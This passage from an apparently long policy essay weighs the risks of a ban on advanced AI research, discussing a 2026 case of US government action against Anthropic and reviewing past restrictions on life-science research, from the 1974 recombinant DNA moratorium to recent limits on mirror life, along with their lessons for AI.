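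He also argues that governments should act before they are certain, because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. That is reasonable for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as tracking chip shipments, but dangerous for steps that are hard to undo. An official who wanted more power could always claim that the last chance was approaching, and Bostrom warns that surveillance systems are difficult to dismantle. An agency that began tracking chips early would still have to justify reading people's messages.

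### Safety powers in the hands of officials

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 offers some evidence of how officials use powers like these. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's newest models. According to Alexander, its reason was that people could use Claude Fable for hacking and terrorism. The government allowed Fable back after Anthropic promised extra safeguards, and the model returned on July 1.

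The order may have been a proper use of a safety power, because the danger was specific, the restriction lasted 19 days, and the company could satisfy the government by improving its product. But the Cato Institute found no public explanation, and without one outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the government has a licensing system in practice, though it had said it was not creating one.

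More troubling, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to help with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its own models threatened national security. A military does have reason to worry that a supplier might change its product, but the Pentagon could have dealt with that by buying from someone else.

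The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court accepted the government's security argument and upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

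The two episodes show that judges may defer to a claim about national security even when there is evidence of retaliation, so someone designing a ban should not rely on the courts alone to prevent abuse. If officials could also halt a company's chips remotely, a power Plan A is eventually meant to give them, they could do serious harm before a judge had heard the case. However, neither episode involved a ban on research, and both involved the same company and administration, so they do not show that officials usually misuse safety powers.

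Some of these dangers depend on how Congress writes the law. It could let inspectors verify the size of a training run without giving them access to customers' conversations, and make it a crime to use inspection data for anything else. It could require officials to publish their reasons for an order within days, and let a judge suspend any order issued without reasons. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. These safeguards would be much easier to maintain for a few hundred large data centers than for everyone who owns a computer.

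## What past bans and moratoria in the life sciences show

Most claims about what an AI ban would do are predictions. Scientists and governments have restricted life-science research for half a century, so we can check similar claims against the results. We can ask whether people obeyed a restriction, whether it spread or ended, what knowledge or treatments were lost, and how much freedom enforcement took away. People generally complied most with restrictions when few had much to gain by breaking them.

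### Seven months without recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They feared the consequences of giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or of putting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria related to those in the human gut. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. Only a few laboratories could have done the experiments at the time.

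The moratorium ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules to replace it. The riskier an experiment looked, the more securely researchers had to contain it. For some experiments they also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, partly because tests had found less danger than many people had feared. In one test, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less likely to infect mice than the virus itself was.

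Researchers mostly followed the guidelines, but not always. In 1977 a San Francisco team working on the rat insulin gene admitted using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and said it had destroyed the results. The rules may also have affected who first made human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England to work with human DNA, and its experiment failed. The company Genentech succeeded that year by building the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. The insulin went on sale in the early 1980s, so any delay to patients was probably short.

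Enforcement took some autonomy from scientists but did not intrude on anyone else's privacy. Scientists had to submit plans to committees, and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. The oversight has lasted much longer than the moratorium. NIH (2026) still makes the guidelines a condition of its grants. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would also cover natural germs and toxins, while promising less bureaucracy for low-risk work. The 1974 case therefore supports both people who say a moratorium can end quickly and those who expect temporary alarm to lead to permanent rules.

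### Cloned babies and a treaty that failed

Dozens of countries have outlawed reproductive cloning since Dolly. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty to ban it, and hardly any government defended cloning babies. But the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to prohibit therapeutic cloning too. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and the next year negotiators gave up on a treaty.

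In March 2005, the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asked governments to prohibit all human cloning that was incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The declaration was not binding, and Britain, which allowed cloning for medical research, voted against it and continued to license the work.

Even without a treaty, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. A company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created human life, announced a birth in December 2002 but never let independent scientists test the baby. The national bans may be part of the reason, but most infertile couples also have better options, and cloning primates is very difficult. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported two live births from 79 cloned monkey embryos transferred into 21 surrogates.

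The bans on reproductive cloning have therefore done little to hold back medicine, and enforcing them has required no special surveillance. It is harder to judge how much banning therapeutic cloning has held it back. In 2006 and 2007 Japanese scientists learned to turn ordinary mouse and human cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, which made therapeutic cloning less important. Legislators who voted for broad bans in 2001 could not have known that scientists would find an alternative.

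### Editing embryos, and the man who did it

Heritable genome editing is a harder test for a ban than cloning because it is much easier to do. It means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child inherits the change and may pass it on. Since 2012 the tool CRISPR has made editing cheap, and thousands of fertility clinics can handle embryos. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions.

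In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that a woman had given birth to twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to protect the children of fathers with HIV. A third edited child was born later. Chinese guidelines forbade what he had done but carried no clear criminal penalty, so a court convicted him of practicing medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then amended its criminal code to cover implanting edited embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

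The prohibition failed in He Jiankui's case, but the scandal strengthened it. Nobody has credibly reported another edited child since, even though many laboratories have the skills to make one. This is some evidence against the claim that banning a cheap technology requires mass surveillance. Fertility doctors can lose their licenses, need willing patients and cannot openly sell an illegal service. But He kept the births secret until he was ready to announce them, although several American scientists knew something of his plans. The authorities did not catch him before the children were born, and someone who never sought fame might have escaped notice.

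In May 2025 two scientific societies and an industry group for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members develop treatments that edit a patient's cells without affecting descendants, so they would lose little from a moratorium, and it might protect their reputation. Parents who carry an inherited disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening embryos. But for a few couples every embryo would have the disease, and a ban takes away one of their few hopes of having a healthy child genetically related to both of them.

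More money now backs embryo editing. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had raised about $30 million to study it. The company said it would not proceed to a pregnancy unless the research showed that editing was safe. Since 2015 Congress has barred regulators from considering applications for such trials, which effectively blocks that step in the US. If wealthy customers begin to want edited children, we will learn more about whether the bans can hold.

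### What happened when Washington limited stem-cell money

The best measurements concern a milder restriction. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research, but only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to create new lines. Many preferred new lines because mouse cells had contaminated most of the old ones.

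Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, examined how American research would have developed without the policy. To measure the research that built on 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, they counted the later papers that cited them. They compared this with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both were exciting fields that American researchers had helped pioneer in 1998, but the federal government had put no special limits on RNA interference.

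Suppose that American scientists write 300 papers a year building on the RNA interference discoveries, and scientists in the rest of the world also write 300. On stem cells, Americans write 180 and everyone else writes 300. If the two fields had the same pattern before the policy, American stem-cell research is now 40% below its expected level. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences that affect both fields alike, such as the general growth of science in Asia.

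| Period | Estimated US shortfall |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. American papers with foreign co-authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterward, which suggests that working with colleagues in more permissive countries helped scientists avoid the restriction.

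The policy announced in August 2001 can hardly have caused most of that year's drop, because Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the drop partly to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but work published early in 2001 must mostly have begun before anyone knew who had won, so some of the drop may have had other causes. The result also depends on the comparison used. Compared with other stem-cell research, American work clearly fell behind only in 2002 and 2003, though this comparison may hide part of the effect because scientists could easily move from one kind of stem cell to the other.

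The study measures America's share, so it cannot show how much knowledge the world lost. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the policy increased stem-cell funding by prompting states, industry and philanthropists to contribute. Harvard's new stem-cell institute had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, roughly twice what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. But donors don't usually rescue laboratories at less famous universities, and even Harvard took a few years to build separate facilities.

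President Obama lifted the restriction on new cell lines in 2009. The restriction had not stopped the research its supporters objected to, and scientists who continued with private money did not risk prison. The main loss of freedom was to scientists without rich donors, who had fewer choices.

### Bird flu, and a prohibition that came back

Risky virology has faced nearly every kind of restriction short of a criminal ban. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government's biosecurity advisers asked journals to leave out details that might help someone make the virus. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on such experiments, which they extended to a year.

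The advisers changed their minds in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full within a few months. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export license before he sent his final manuscript to an American journal. This requirement restricted publishing in a country with strong protection for speech, but it delayed the paper only briefly.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected around 20 projects at first, though NIH soon let some of them resume. A new review system replaced the pause in December 2017. By 2019, reviewers had approved more work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

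People dispute whether the pause held because they disagree about what it covered. During those years, NIH funded experiments with bat coronaviruses in Wuhan because it had concluded that the pause didn't cover them. Critics think it should have. An agency that decides which of its own grants are too dangerous has a conflict of interest. Biosafety advocates have long wanted an independent body to decide instead, which would require an act of Congress (Reason, 2025).

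On May 5, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. Two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, NIH stopped accepting grant applications for such work. The administration was supposed to publish a permanent policy within 120 days but took more than a year.

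The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which finally appeared in July, forbids federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that is meant to cause, or risks causing, any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent board will review borderline projects. A scientist or institution that fails to report dangerous research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until the board and detailed guidance existed.

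In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and reads it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But the American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) warns that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its concern is reasonable, because one outcome the policy lists is changing which species or tissues an agent can infect, and researchers routinely adapt human viruses to mice to test vaccines. Whether the policy prohibits that work depends on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

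The policy still applies only to federally funded research, and according to its first footnote, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. But universities that receive federal life-science grants must now also report dangerous research they fund from other sources, which extends the government's influence beyond its own projects. Purely computational research is exempt, so a scientist may use software to design a more dangerous virus that a federal grant could not be used to make. The exemption does not apply if the research involves a foreign country or organization that the government distrusts.

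No one has a good estimate of the benefits lost to these restrictions. Flu researchers say the 2011 experiments identified mutations to watch for in wild birds, while critics doubt that this has prevented any outbreak. It is equally hard to estimate how many accidents the restrictions prevented.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

In the cases so far, violators stood to gain fame, money or knowledge. The worst violation involved biological weapons, which also offered military power. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and helped administer it, but then greatly expanded its own weapons program. It hid much of the program in Biopreparat, an organization that supposedly made vaccines and other civilian products.

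The Soviet biological weapons program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years some Western scientists believed them. Foreign governments learned the scale of the program only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

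Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected this mistake, but the treaty provided for none. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' secrets and still miss violations.

Nearly every country has now joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and no government openly claims a right to germ weapons. This is an achievement, because a government that wants them has to hide the work even from many of its own people. The treaty has also hindered science very little, because it allows peaceful research. Its lack of inspections spared legitimate laboratories but also let the Soviet Union continue its weapons program for almost two decades.

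### Mirror life, before anyone can make it

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed DNA. Chemists can make the opposite versions, which last longer in the body because enzymes do not fit them. In principle, somebody could one day build a whole bacterium from these mirror-image molecules.

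In December 2024, nearly 40 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. According to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, they feared that immune systems would not recognize the bacteria and that the viruses and amoebas that attack ordinary bacteria would not attack these. The bacteria might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try to create them without strong new evidence of safety.

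Several scientists who signed the warning about mirror bacteria were giving up their own research goal. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included recipients of a $3 million federal grant, awarded in 2019, to design and build mirror cells. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of them credit past breakthroughs to researchers' freedom but still want work toward mirror bacteria to stop. Their warning is unusually credible because they were restricting their own work and had no rival to harm.

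Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, makes the most developed case for continuing basic research. Zhu (2025) writes in *Nature* that banning mirror-molecule work now would be like banning alternating current before cities were electrified. He argues that if a danger this distant justified a moratorium, similar dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science would justify many more. He also describes how hard the work is. His team spent nearly four years making one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, and is still years from success.

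Zhu values open-ended exploration for its own sake, but he does not claim that scientists have a right to make mirror bacteria. He says that prohibiting any organism that could endanger health or the environment should be uncontroversial. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, sounds more absolute when he compares the warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime, but his reasons are prudential. He thinks that mirror bacteria would compete poorly and that the threat is too remote to justify losing benefits now. David Perrin, a Canadian biochemist, also doubts the danger. He told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in some animals and that several existing antibiotics should still work.

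The practical dispute is about where research should stop. John Glass, who signed the warning, sees no reason to prohibit mirror molecules as drugs. A mirror ribosome could make such drugs much faster, but it would also be an essential part of a mirror cell. Issues in Science and Technology's *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* argues that the original warning didn't make clear where to stop, and points out that, taken to an extreme, "precursor knowledge" could include all biochemistry. The Sanders–Casar bill's list of precursor traits has the same weakness.

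Zhu would wait until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, and then decide on further rules. That would leave years of useful research unrestricted, and he expects there would still be time to act because a mirror version would be much harder to build. Sebastian Oehm, who develops mirror proteins, prefers to draw the line well before the final danger, since even a small violation of a late limit could be disastrous. Oehm has the better argument if getting from an ordinary cell to a mirror cell would be quick, because legislatures act slowly. If it would take decades, Zhu's checkpoint is good enough and restricts less research.

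A footnote in the July 2026 US policy on dangerous research bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the RAND research institute, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States not to pursue mirror life even if it suspects that others are. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and screening of synthetic DNA orders. The voluntary halt seems to be holding so far, but nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in the past two years anyway.

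### What the cases cannot show

Most of these restrictions covered things that few people badly wanted. There is no large market for cloned children, and a mirror bacterium has no obvious military advantage over existing germs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. Where people had more to gain, as with stem cells and germ weapons, they found ways around the rules or broke them. Seven cases are too few to prove a general pattern, but incentives probably matter.

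The funding limits are also weak evidence about bans. Scientists who switched to private money after 2001 were obeying the policy, so their recovery shows that people will look for other legal sources of support, not that they would have broken a criminal law. A prohibition might have been more effective, but it would also have restricted freedom more.

Secret violations also make it hard to judge how well a ban works, because a lack of reported violations may mean that the ban is working or that violators have kept quiet. He Jiankui's experiment came to light when he was preparing to announce it, and the full extent of Biopreparat became known through defectors. If only one violation in five became public, one known case of embryo editing would suggest about five in all, but nobody knows the true fraction.

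Finally, we cannot observe what would have happened without the restriction. The absence of cloned babies might be due to law, professional disgust or poor technique. The stem-cell study had a comparison field, but the size of the effect it found depended on the comparison used.

### How far the lessons carry to AI

The 1974 moratorium appeals to people who want AI companies to pause, because a small group of experts stopped voluntarily and resumed once they had rules. Frontier AI is also in the hands of a small group. But biologists depended on a common funder that could make the rules a condition of its grants, whereas AI companies compete for investors and customers. When campaigners asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory agreed to one. Biologists could also test their worst fears safely on mice, and there is no equally safe way to test a superintelligence.

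Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* suggests that AI may not have followed the example of mirror life because the stakes are too high. Timing also matters, because the mirror-life scientists spoke up before there was a product or industry to defend or a rival army to worry about, and AI now has all three. Mirror life is therefore a better model for AI abilities that nobody has yet built or sold than for systems that already earn companies billions of dollars.

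Very few gene-edited babies have been born, which shows that professional norms can restrain a cheap technology without surveillance of every laboratory. This is encouraging for a ban on AI only if a few violations would be tolerable. He Jiankui put three children at risk by editing their genes as embryos, while supporters of an AI ban fear that one rogue project could kill everyone. Other scientists also had little reason to compete with him, because an edited child gives its maker no power over other people.

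The Soviet case is the most worrying precedent, since governments see AI as a source of military power. But violations of an AI ban would be harder to hide. Biopreparat could conceal weapons work in what looked like vaccine plants, with equipment that any country might buy. The largest AI models still depend on specialized chips that inspectors could count, though violations would become easier to hide if training came to need far fewer chips.

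Limits on public money are the least useful guide to AI, which is mostly privately funded. Still, the stem-cell study found that the richest institutions recovered fastest. A stronger law may likewise constrain the richest AI companies least, because they could afford foreign data centers, lawyers and lobbyists that a university could not.

None of these restrictions led to anything like a police state, which counts against the claim that every research ban must end in one. But most limited freedom only slightly because governments barely enforced them, and an AI ban meant to prevent even one violation would need stricter enforcement.

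| Case | Did it hold? | Did it spread or end? | What was lost? | Cost in freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Ended in seven months; lasting rules followed | Months of research | Committee review; a local halt in Cambridge |
| Reproductive cloning bans | No proven cloned child | Many national bans; UN treaty failed | Little | Small |
| Heritable genome editing | One known violator, three children | Spread; tougher law in China | An option for a few couples | Criminal penalties, little monitoring |
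| US stem-cell funding limits, 2001–09 | Yes, but private money continued the work | Ended | A temporary drop in America's share | Greatest for scientists without donors |
| Risky virology since 2012 | Mostly, with disputes over coverage | Funding pause ended in 2017; restrictions returned in 2025 | Unknown | Review, reporting and one export license |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Massive Soviet violation | Spread almost worldwide | Little peaceful research | Very small; no inspections |
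| Mirror life since 2024 | Apparently, but nobody can make it yet | Spreading; no treaty | Little so far | Small so far |
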